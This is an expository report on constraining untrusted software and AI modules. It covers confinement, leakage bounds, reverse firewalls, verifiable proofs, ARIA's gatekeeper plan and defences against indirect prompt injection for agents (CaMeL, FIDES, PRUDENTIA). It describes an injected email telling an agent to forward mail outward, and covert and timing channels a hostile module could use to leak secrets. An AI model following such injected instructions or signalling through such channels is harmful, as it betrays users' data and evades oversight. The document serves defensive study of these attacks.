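Many systems contain more than one untrusted module. *Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for this case on an idealised version of CHERIoT, a platform that isolates software in compartments. In one example, a trusted compartment has two memory cells, b and c, both containing 0. It gives unknown compartment B write access to b and calls it. When B returns, c must still contain 0. The trusted compartment then stores 42 in b, gives unknown compartment C write access to c and calls it. When C returns, b must still contain 42.

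Both conditions hold for every possible B and C, provided that neither can call the other. If either could, B could pass its capability for b to C. The guarantee therefore depends on the connections between B and C, as it did for the two modules that each held half a secret.

Every call between compartments passes through the *switcher*, which is about 150 lines of assembly code. Rousseau and colleagues verified the switcher, but nobody has verified the loader that sets up the compartments, so users still have to trust the loader.

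The switcher also lets the trusted compartment lend B a capability for a single call. The trusted compartment marks the capability so that B can keep it only in registers or on the stack, the memory for calls in progress. The switcher clears B's part of the stack when B returns, so B can't use the capability later. However, B can copy any number it read through the capability into its own permanent memory, and it keeps that information after losing the capability. Rousseau and colleagues do not consider confidentiality.

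### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to an untrusted program, the "service". The service may do its job badly or leak the data to the service's owner. Unlike bad work, a leak usually leaves no evidence in the results. The *confinement problem* is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

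One sufficient rule is total isolation, under which the service remembers nothing between calls and never calls another program. Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system would break it. He proposed letting a confined program call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined.

The operating system must then be trustworthy. Lampson divided the paths it must guard into three categories. *Storage channels* are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce for others, such as its bill. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the service's load on the system.

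To close the legitimate and covert channels, the caller must decide everything that goes into them, and the operating system must enforce those decisions. The bill is a legitimate channel, for example, and the caller can calculate it from published prices, leaving the service only the right to refuse the job. Covert channels are harder to close, because the operating system may have to slow the service to the pace the caller sets.

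According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, but closing the covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

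### Non-interference

The usual definition of leaking nothing is *non-interference*, which requires that changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. Write C[M](s, p) for the public outputs of wrapper C with module M inside, given secret inputs s and public inputs p. Non-interference requires that

C[M](s, p) = C[M](s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

The definition compares two runs, so watching one run can't show that a system meets it. Suppose a pump's public display shows 4.7 for a patient with a secret diagnosis. One controller might show 4.7 for everybody, and another might show 4.7 for this diagnosis and 4.6 for all others. This patient's run looks the same under both controllers, though only the second reveals the diagnosis. A halting monitor sees only one run at a time, so it can't enforce secrecy.

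One pair of runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs disproves non-interference, but proving it requires an argument that covers every pair of runs with the same public inputs. Rousseau and colleagues note that earlier work on capability machines gave such an argument for confidentiality, using a relation between two executions instead of a condition on one.

Non-interference becomes very restrictive when M can be anything. If M receives the secret and can cause two different public outputs, some possible M picks between them according to the secret. The wrapper can guarantee non-interference for every M only by withholding the secret from M or by removing M's influence over the public outputs. A designer can combine these methods by running two copies of the module. The first copy gets only public inputs and produces the public outputs. The second gets all the inputs,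 and its outputs go only to people who may see the secrets. The copies mustn't share memory, and the second mustn't affect when the first one's outputs appear. Information-flow control, which some designers now apply to language-model agents, enforces rules like these by tracking where data goes. The drawback is that the public outputs can't make any use of the secret.

The definition can also reject systems that leak nothing. Other slides from Purdue University make this point with a cipher, and the one-time pad shows the same problem. With a fixed key, changing the message changes the ciphertext, so the pad fails the strict definition even though an outsider without the key learns nothing. Comparing the probabilities of the ciphertexts over all keys solves this, since those probabilities don't depend on the message.

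*Nondeducibility*, a weaker definition, requires only that an observer can't rule out any secret. The slides point out that this still allows probabilistic guesses. If each bit of the key were 0 with 99% probability, the observer couldn't rule out any message but could guess each bit correctly 99% of the time.

### Counting the possible outputs

A designer who can't prevent all leakage can still bound it by counting the module's possible outputs. A module that chooses among N allowed outputs conveys at most log₂ N bits each time. Over k outputs there are Nᵏ possible sequences, so the total is at most k log₂ N bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text at eight bits each.

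We can also express the bound as a limit on guessing. Suppose an observer's best guess at the secret would be right with probability q before the module outputs anything. After seeing the output, the observer makes one guess, which can be different for each of the N possible outputs. Each of these possible guesses matches the secret with probability at most q, so the observer succeeds with probability at most Nq, however the module chooses its output. For a random 128-bit key, 100 yes-or-no answers raise the chance of a correct guess to at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹²⁸, or about one in 268 million. After 128 answers, the bound reaches 1 and gives no protection.

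N must include everything that an observer can distinguish. Silence counts as an output if the module can choose it, and so does the moment when an answer arrives. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe timing channels as those that transmit information by when something happens, not what happens. These choices can add up to far more than the answers themselves:

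| What the module can choose each time | Options | Most bits in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed moment | 2 | 1,000 |
| Yes, no or silence, at a fixed moment | 3 | 1,585 |
| Yes or no, in any one of 60 seconds | 120 | 6,907 |

The wrapper can restore the limit of 1,000 by releasing exactly one answer at the end of each minute and sending "no" if the module has provided nothing.

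The same calculation applies to the pump. If the firmware accepts rates from 2 to 10 with two decimal places, the controller has 801 options, or about 9.6 bits, every minute. Anyone who can read the rates could receive up to 13,890 bits a day. Rounding to whole numbers leaves nine options and 4,565 bits a day, and allowing only one change an hour cuts this to 76. Both restrictions make the patient's dosing less precise.

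The bound doesn't measure how much the information matters. One yes-or-no answer can disclose whether a patient has a particular disease. The bound also covers only the channels the designer counted, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Reverse firewalls

Counting gives little protection when the outputs are cryptographic messages, because these contain long random numbers. An attacker who has tampered with the machine that chooses the numbers could use them to carry a great deal of information. A *cryptographic reverse firewall*, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015, sits between the machine and the network and replaces that randomness with its own.

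*Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues, 2022) brings this idea into Canetti's framework. It splits each participant into a *core*, which holds the secrets and produces the messages, and a firewall, which holds none of the participant's secrets and sanitises messages in both directions.

In their commitment protocol, the core commits to a bit using a random exponent α. The firewall generates its own random exponent β and multiplies two numbers in the message by known bases raised to the power β. This changes the exponent from α to α + β and leaves the bit unchanged. The firewall needs neither α nor the bit to do this.

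Suppose the exponents wrap around at 11 (real ones are vastly larger). If the core chooses α = 7 and the firewall picks β = 9, they add to 16, so the message leaves with exponent 5. Since β is random, all 11 possible results are equally likely whatever α was, so the outgoing exponent reveals nothing the core encoded in α. When the core later opens the commitment, the firewall adds β to the exponent the core reveals, and the recipient's check succeeds.

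This works only if the core sends properly formed messages. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore consider *specious* cores, which no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. The tester may exchange messages with the core but can't rewind it or see its random choices. They prove that a core can pass every such test and still signal to an attacker who shares a secret with it, so the firewall has to remove the signal.

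The security definition specifies how the ideal system must treat a participant for each combination of core and firewall. A "semi-honest" firewall follows its instructions but shows the attacker everything it sees.

| Core | Firewall | Treatment in the ideal system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest or semi-honest | Honest |
| Specious | Honest | Honest |
| Honest | Malicious | Isolated from the network |
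| Specious | Semi-honest or malicious | Malicious |
| Malicious | Any | Malicious |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their protocols for commitments and coin tossing meet this definition, assuming a common reference string and that a standard problem about exponents is hard to solve. They also adapt a general method for computing jointly on private inputs. Because they work within the universal composability framework, designers can build larger protocols from these parts without repeating the proofs.

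The participant can remain protected if the core is honest but the firewall leaks, or if the firewall is honest but the core is specious, but not if both fail. With a specious core, the firewall must keep its random choices secret, and the core must have no other route to the network. The participant must also trust whoever generated the reference string.

No firewall of this kind can handle a core that may do anything. Such a core could send either a valid proof or a string of zeros, depending on one bit of its secret. The firewall can't replace the zeros with a valid proof, because making one requires the secret.

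A learned module is usually closer to this unrestricted core than to a specious one, because its outputs rarely have to match a specification. A wrapper can still remove choices that make no difference to the user. If a module returns a list of ten patients who need attention, it can arrange their names in 3,628,800 ways, so the order could carry almost 22 bits. The wrapper can remove all of those bits by sorting the list alphabetically. The module still chooses which ten patients to name, and the wrapper can't randomise that choice without making the list useless.

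## How can an untrusted module still do useful work?

The wrappers described so far limit what a module can do, but none of them can check whether its answers are right. The pump firmware delivers 7 units an hour whether the patient needs 7 or 3. For some tasks, though, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The wrapper can then let the module find answers and forward only those that pass the check.

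Cryptographers call the untrusted party the *prover* and the trusted one the *verifier*. Here the module is the prover, and the verifier is part of the wrapper.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a module multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. The standard method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries, so a wrapper that redid the work would need a billion. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result that requires less computation.

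The wrapper picks a list r of 1,000 random bits and compares (rA)B with rC. If C is the product AB, the two are always equal. Multiplying a list by a matrix takes a million multiplications, and each trial does this three times, for a total of about 3 million.

A two-by-two case shows how it catches errors. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the module returns 51 instead of 50.

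| r | (rA)B | rC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 22) | (19, 22) | Agree |
| (0, 1) | (43, 50) | (43, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (62, 72) | (62, 73) | Differ |

Half of the lists reveal the error, and for larger matrices at least half always do. If C is wrong in row i and column j, we can pair each possible list r with the one that differs from it only in bit i. Switching that bit changes the gap between (rA)B and rC in column j by exactly the size of the error, so the two lists in a pair can't both pass.

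After 20 independent trials, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and the wrapper has done about 60 million multiplications. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking the computations of language models, gives a version that uses arithmetic in a finite field. In this version, r can contain any elements of the field, and a wrong product passes one trial with probability at most one divided by the field's size. If the field has more than a million elements, a single trial brings that probability below one in a million.

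The module must send C before the wrapper picks r. If the module could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could write anything in the second row of C. The wrapper's source of random numbers is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

This check saves little work when a matrix is multiplied by a single list of numbers. *Maverick* notes that it then takes about as many operations as the multiplication itself. Language models do many such multiplications when they generate text one piece at a time.

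### Completeness and soundness

Write F(x) for the correct answer to a question x. A good verifier V has two properties.

- *Completeness:* there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets V to accept F(x) with probability 1.
- *Soundness:* for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y, V accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the *soundness error*. For Freivalds' check with 20 trials, it is about one in a million.

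Soundness is a worst-case guarantee like the one for the pump, since it covers every module. Unlike the firmware's range of 2 to 10, it concerns whether the answer is right. Completeness is a much weaker guarantee, because it means only that some prover would succeed, and the module in use may not be that prover. A module that always returns a matrix of zeros leaves soundness intact but does no useful work. The designer can therefore prove soundness by studying the verifier alone, but has to test the module to find out how useful it is.

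When V rejects an answer, the wrapper can query the module again. The error probabilities add up, as they did for composed protocols, so the probability that V accepts a wrong answer within k attempts is at most ks.

### Witnesses and questions

Freivalds' verifier needs only the answer, but often the prover has to supply more. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a *witness* with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has corrupted that output. The paper addresses accidental bugs, but a checker that accepts only valid witnesses works just as well against a hostile program.

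Suppose a pharmacist wants to divide some drugs between two infusion bags, and certain pairs react with each other. If this is possible, the module can list which drug goes in which bag, and the checker confirms that no reacting pair shares one. If not, the module can list an odd number of drugs that form a loop, each reacting with the next. The drugs would have to alternate between bags around the loop, so with five drugs the last would share a bag with the first, which it reacts with. Mehlhorn uses this standard graph problem to introduce the idea in lecture slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*. He and Stefan Näher adopted witnesses in 1995 as the design principle for LEDA, a large software library.

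Other claims have no short witness, but a verifier can still test them by asking questions. Imagine a nurse with two vials that look identical to her, and a module with an optical sensor that claims the contents differ. She secretly picks one vial at random, puts it in front of the sensor and asks which it is. If the contents are the same, the module can only guess, and it survives 20 rounds with probability one in a million. The nurse ends up convinced of a difference she can't see. (She would be wrong if one vial had a scratch that the sensor could pick up.)

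Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes *interactive proofs*, an idea from the 1980s, as a way for an untrusted prover to guarantee that it performed a computation correctly. Every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. The honest prover may need that much time too, so for practical use researchers look for *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover runs in reasonable time and the verifier is much faster still.

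If a set of logical conditions can all hold, an assignment of values that satisfies them proves it, but if they can't, the usual proof is a long chain of deductions called a resolution refutation. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) lets a verifier question several provers instead of reading the chain. On problems with up to 250 variables, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker, while the provers did about 150 times the work of an ordinary solver.

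### Models that prove their own answers

A learned module produces witnesses only if it is trained to. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as β-*self-proving* if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound, and the model is not part of it. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, such a model is right at least β − s of the time. More usefully, anyone who receives an answer can use the verifier to check that particular answer.

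The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model must also supply two integers, one to multiply each input, so that the products add up to the answer. Here they are 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks whether the products add up to the answer and whether the answer divides both inputs.

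A false answer always fails at least one of the checks, so the soundness error is exactly zero. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 divides both numbers, but every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair of integer coefficients makes 1.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in three ways.

- In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate answers together with proofs that the verifier would accept.
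- In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed sometimes, so this follows some transcript learning.
- In *annotated* transcript learning, the training examples also show intermediate steps of Euclid's method for finding the divisor.

They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

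| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| With verifier feedback added | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, more than a third of the answers were right but lacked a valid proof, so a wrapper would have withheld them all. Verifier feedback helped but took over a month on one graphics processor, whereas each annotated run took about 75 minutes. The annotated models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so they did more than copy out Euclid's method.

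The task is easy and doesn't need a neural network, since Euclid's method solves it perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, and that answering a question and proving the answer are different abilities. Each new task also required its own trained model.

The check also helps limit what a hostile module can leak. The same answer has many proofs (4 × 212 − 5 × 159 is also 53), so the module could send signals through its choice of proof. But the wrapper can discard the proof after checking it and release only the 53. Because the right answer is unique, the module then controls only whether an answer appears and, unless the wrapper fixes the timing, when it appears.

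Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. However, a model trained with a verifier comes with no guarantee if nobody runs the verifier on its later answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes self-proving models, whose answers are checked by a fixed verifier when the model is used, from work that uses verification only in training.

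### Spot checks

Many tasks depend on facts that no short program contains, such as human judgements or the contents of a large database. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether one untrusted prover can still convince a verifier that puts only a few questions to the human or the database. (Earlier work got around the problem by having two models argue against each other, which requires one of them to be truthful.)

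The main approach covers *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change. Suppose an assessment rests on 10,000 human judgements, and changing 100 or fewer of them would not alter the result. A module that does the remaining calculation correctly can reach a false result only by misreporting more than 100 judgements. If it does, and the wrapper puts 460 of the questions, chosen at random, to real people, the wrapper will catch at least one misreported judgement with probability above 99%.

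The same sample is nearly useless for a legal contract that fails if any one of 10,000 passages is wrong. If the module misreports a single passage, the wrapper catches it less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can handle every computation of this kind.

In the full protocol, besides sampling, the wrapper must check that the module asked the right questions. Because later questions may depend on earlier answers, the module could invent a different history each time the wrapper checked. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the module send checksums of all its questions and answers at the start, which commits it to one history.

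Spot checks can also cover how a module was trained. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way for an untrusted trainer to show that a model learned from the declared data and nothing else. A program records a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters after every update. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data leads from one state to the next. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computers. A hospital could use a valid record to confirm what data its controller learned from, but not to predict how the controller will behave.

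### When the verifier can be wrong

Everything above assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. If a person or a second learned model does the checking, soundness no longer follows from a proof about a program. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as verifiers and claims no formal soundness for them, because a model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones. The paper instead measures how well their verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

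*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies a stronger requirement for learned verifiers, that on most problems from a given distribution they accept no false chain of reasoning. This guarantee holds for any prover, but an attacker who can choose the problem may pick one the guarantee doesn't cover.

Another approach is to separate solving from proving, since the best solver may write poor proofs. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model finds the answer and a second rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver doesn't have to change. In the divisor experiment, by contrast, each model that learned to give proofs answered slightly less accurately than the one that didn't.

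### Proof assistants

Proof assistants, the programs that checked some of the security proofs above, are the clearest working case. A user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. In Lean, for example, a small part of the program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether people spent years on the proof or a neural network produced it in an afternoon by trial and error. Amit and colleagues point out that learned provers for Lean and similar systems are already self-proving models, each built for one particular verifier.

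The kernel's soundness doesn't depend on the prover, but if the prover fails to find a proof, the user learns nothing about whether the statement is true.

Suppose a company publishes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company can use, and only some of them come with Lean proofs. A reader who doubts one of these proofs can run Lean's kernel to check whether it is valid, without trusting the company or its model. Mathematicians have to read the other manuscripts line by line, and fluent writing can make them miss a gap in the argument, though it has no effect on the kernel's check.

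The kernel leaves people to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which went unproved for well over a century, is that *for every* number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If the formal version has *for some* N instead, the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof that takes N = 1 and p = 3.

Someone must read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses, though not the proof. Fixing the statement before the module starts work is safest, because a module that writes both the statement and the proof could choose an easy statement that looks like the hard one. The module might also add an axiom that immediately implies the theorem, so the wrapper should list the axioms each proof uses. A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean reads it, so a careful wrapper isolates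 that step and has a separate copy of the kernel check the finished proof.

The theorem can also be about a program. An untrusted model could write new firmware for the drug pump, along with a proof that every rate the pump delivers lies between 2 and 10. The hospital would check the proof and install the firmware without trusting the model that wrote it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend this approach from software to physical systems such as electricity grids. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the plan for the programme, which Dalrymple directs. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) puts the programme's funding at £59 million and describes it as building a mathematical box for a powerful genie. The genie gets a well-specified problem, and its answer leaves the box only if it passes a check. Baez quotes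 Dalrymple as saying that he has in mind systems too powerful to put on the internet, but not so clever that they would be impossible to contain.

The box in Dalrymple's plan is a *gatekeeper*, and it requires AI to do three jobs.

1. Advanced models help experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification of what counts as safe.
2. Advanced models search for proofs that a controller will meet the specification, usually as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They write each proof out as a *certificate*, and a checker that people have formally verified accepts or rejects it.
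3. A training process turns a powerful model into a neural network whose behaviour is easy to prove things about. This network becomes the controller.

In the second job, an untrusted model searches and a small trusted program checks what it finds, as in a proof assistant. Dalrymple wants the guarantee to cover an infinite family of starting conditions, which no finite set of tests could do.

The world model connects the guarantee to the physical world. To prove that a patient will probably avoid an overdose, the gatekeeper needs equations for what the drug does in the body, just as the shield did. No kernel can check those equations against a real patient. Dalrymple therefore requires teams of people to audit the world model, and calls it a root of trust. The model's language must be readable by the auditors and usable by a proof checker. It must also be able to express uncertainty both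 when the experts know the probabilities and when they don't.

The third job departs from the approach in the rest of this report. The gatekeeper treats the models that write world models and search for proofs as opaque, but not the controller it is about to deploy. A certificate proves the first of the two claims about the pump, that one particular network M₀ satisfies its specification. A certified controller can do more than an arbitrary module inside a wrapper, because it may take actions that would be dangerous if a worse network chose them. But retraining the controller voids the certificate, and the network must be simple enough to prove things about, so the designers train it to be.

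Dalrymple's revised plan is less strict about proof than the first version. It allows probability estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided the method includes adversarial training. A checker can't verify such an estimate the way it verifies a proof, so a gatekeeper that used one would require trust in more than its kernel.

The programme later changed course. It had funded many teams of category theorists to design languages for world models and specifications, and David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate their work. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, Dalrymple has since released all but a few of those teams from the main project to work on whatever they want. Baez was watching from outside and apologised in advance for any errors. In his account, three parts remain: software for programming with category theory, a general theory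 of how to build systems from smaller ones, and example applications. Myers and others were to write up the whole scheme in about 300 pages by September 2026.

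## What does worst-case protection cost in usefulness?

Protection has already reduced usefulness in several examples. The warehouse robot drove more slowly near the wall, and the unchecked access lists refused requests that the policies allow. Researchers usually have to measure such losses, but when an algorithm uses a module only for predictions, they can sometimes calculate the exact loss from not trusting those predictions.

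### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but doesn't know how many days they will ski. In hindsight, the cheapest option is to rent throughout if they ski fewer than 100 days and to buy on the first day if they ski more. The lowest possible cost is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller.

Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst this costs 199 when 100 would have been enough, about twice the best cost. No fixed rule can guarantee a ratio much below 2, but a skier who picks the buying day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the expected ratio to about 1.58.

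Now suppose a learned module forecasts the number of days. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys algorithms that use such predictions without trusting them. Each algorithm is described by two ratios of its cost to the best possible cost, and lower is better for both. *Consistency* is the highest ratio when the prediction is exactly right. *Robustness* is the highest ratio for any prediction at all, so it is a worst-case guarantee that covers every module.

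A skier who believes the forecast completely has a perfect consistency of 1 but no robustness. If the module forecasts 10 days and the skier rents for 5,000, they pay 50 times the lowest possible cost, and this ratio has no upper limit.

Purohit and colleagues proposed a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the module forecasts 100 days or more, the skier buys at the start of day 100λ. Otherwise the skier buys at the start of day 100/λ, if they ski that long. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200.

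| Forecast | Actual days | Skier pays | Best cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 100 or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Under 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| 100 or more | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 | 200 or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The first two forecasts are right, and the last two are wrong in the most expensive way. So the skier pays at most about 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and never more than 3 times that cost even if it is wrong.

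For a general purchase price B, the rule has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ. If the module correctly forecasts many days, the skier pays at most λB in rent and then B for the skis, when B alone would have been enough. If that forecast is wrong and the skier stops on the day of the purchase, they have paid almost the same amount, but renting would have cost only λB. Dividing λB + B by λB gives 1 + 1/λ. Wrongly forecasting few days leads to the same ratio, because the skier pays B/λ in rent and then B for the skis, when B alone would have been enough.

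Setting λ to 0.1 gives 1.1 and 11. Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that no deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5 whenever the forecast is right, and the module forecasts a very large number of days. The skier must then buy by day 51, since buying later would cost more than 150 in total. If the forecast is wrong and the skier buys on day 51 but stops that same day, they have paid 150 when renting would have cost 51, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier and stopping that day gives a higher ratio. As the purchase price grows, this lower bound approaches 3, and the same reasoning gives 1 + 1/λ for any other λ.

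Consistency and robustness don't describe how an algorithm's performance changes when a forecast is slightly wrong. If the module forecasts 100 days and the skier stops after 90, the ratio is 149/90, or about 1.66. Some algorithms have a third guarantee, *smoothness*, which limits the ratio according to the size of the error. Zhao and colleagues warn that an algorithm can have the best possible consistency and robustness and still perform badly after a tiny error, as some rules for deciding when to exchange currency do.

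The calculation works because the skier can do everything without the module. The forecast affects only when the skier buys skis, and we know what the best decision would have cost. An AI agent that answers email and pays bills has no such fallback, and nobody can write a formula for the best way to do its work, so its designers have to compare how many tasks it completes with and without protection.

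### How CaMeL and FIDES separate plans from data

Most of these measurements concern *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow instructions from either.

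CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two apart. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. One example is the request "send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Ana's last message".

1. A planning model reads the request, but none of the emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds Ana's message, extracts the address, finds the minutes and sends them.
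2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no access to tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, and they follow the value wherever it goes. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tags and decides whether the call may go ahead.

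An attacker who controls Ana's message can change the address but can't add a step to the program. The policy then determines whether an address from that source may receive the minutes.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source was, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

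When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or to a separate model with no tools. It can also read the variable's contents, but then its whole context becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy check applies one or both of two rules, depending on the tool. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. The agent may send data only to people whom the data's label allows to read it.

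In one test, a user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted, so FIDES hides them. The planner asks the separate model whether the rating is above 4, opens only the answer, "true", and makes the booking. If the system forces that answer to be true or false, a malicious review can contribute at most one bit to the planner's decision, though that bit may be wrong. (Costa and colleagues describe this restriction but left it out of their experiments, because most of the tasks didn't need it.)

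FIDES controls where data goes but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered full non-interference too restrictive for agents.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these papers use, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested several agents built on OpenAI's o1 model, without attacks. The middle column of the table shows results for an ordinary agent with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables.

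| Setting | No protection | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

In separate tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against any agent with policy checks. When FIDES ran with its checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and then following instructions it found there.

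The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks are *data-dependent*, meaning the right next step depends on what the untrusted data contains. In the workspace, the share is 5%. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent that does this for a genuine file will also do it for a forged one, so a policy that blocks the attack must block the task too. Costa and colleagues read through the failures with GPT-4o and found that most were tasks the policy is meant to block. The benchmark counts these as lost usefulness, though a bank might prefer to have them blocked.

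Some of the successes are lucky. One agent that couldn't read the descriptions of the user's bank transactions had to find the price of a New Year's gift. It reported the amount of the only payment dated 1 January, and was right.

### Human approval

When a policy check fails, the system can ask the user for approval instead of refusing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts approvals as well as completed tasks. It also presents PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner can see the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must state why it needs the contents and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to *endorse* the data, which marks the data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of giving the ten separate approvals that the ordinary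 method would require.

The next table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 and no attacks. The unprotected agent asks for approval before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The last column is the total number of approvals across all the tasks an agent completed.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With no limit | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
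| Unprotected | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Checks only | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With this model, the protected agents completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected one. PRUDENTIA's lead in the "no limit" column may have little to do with security, since its planner also has longer instructions and an explicit planning step. The result depends on the model, because a weaker one often fails to keep track of the variables. With the older GPT-4o and no limit on approvals, the unprotected agent completed 72.2% of the tasks, FIDES 56.3% and PRUDENTIA 61.4%.

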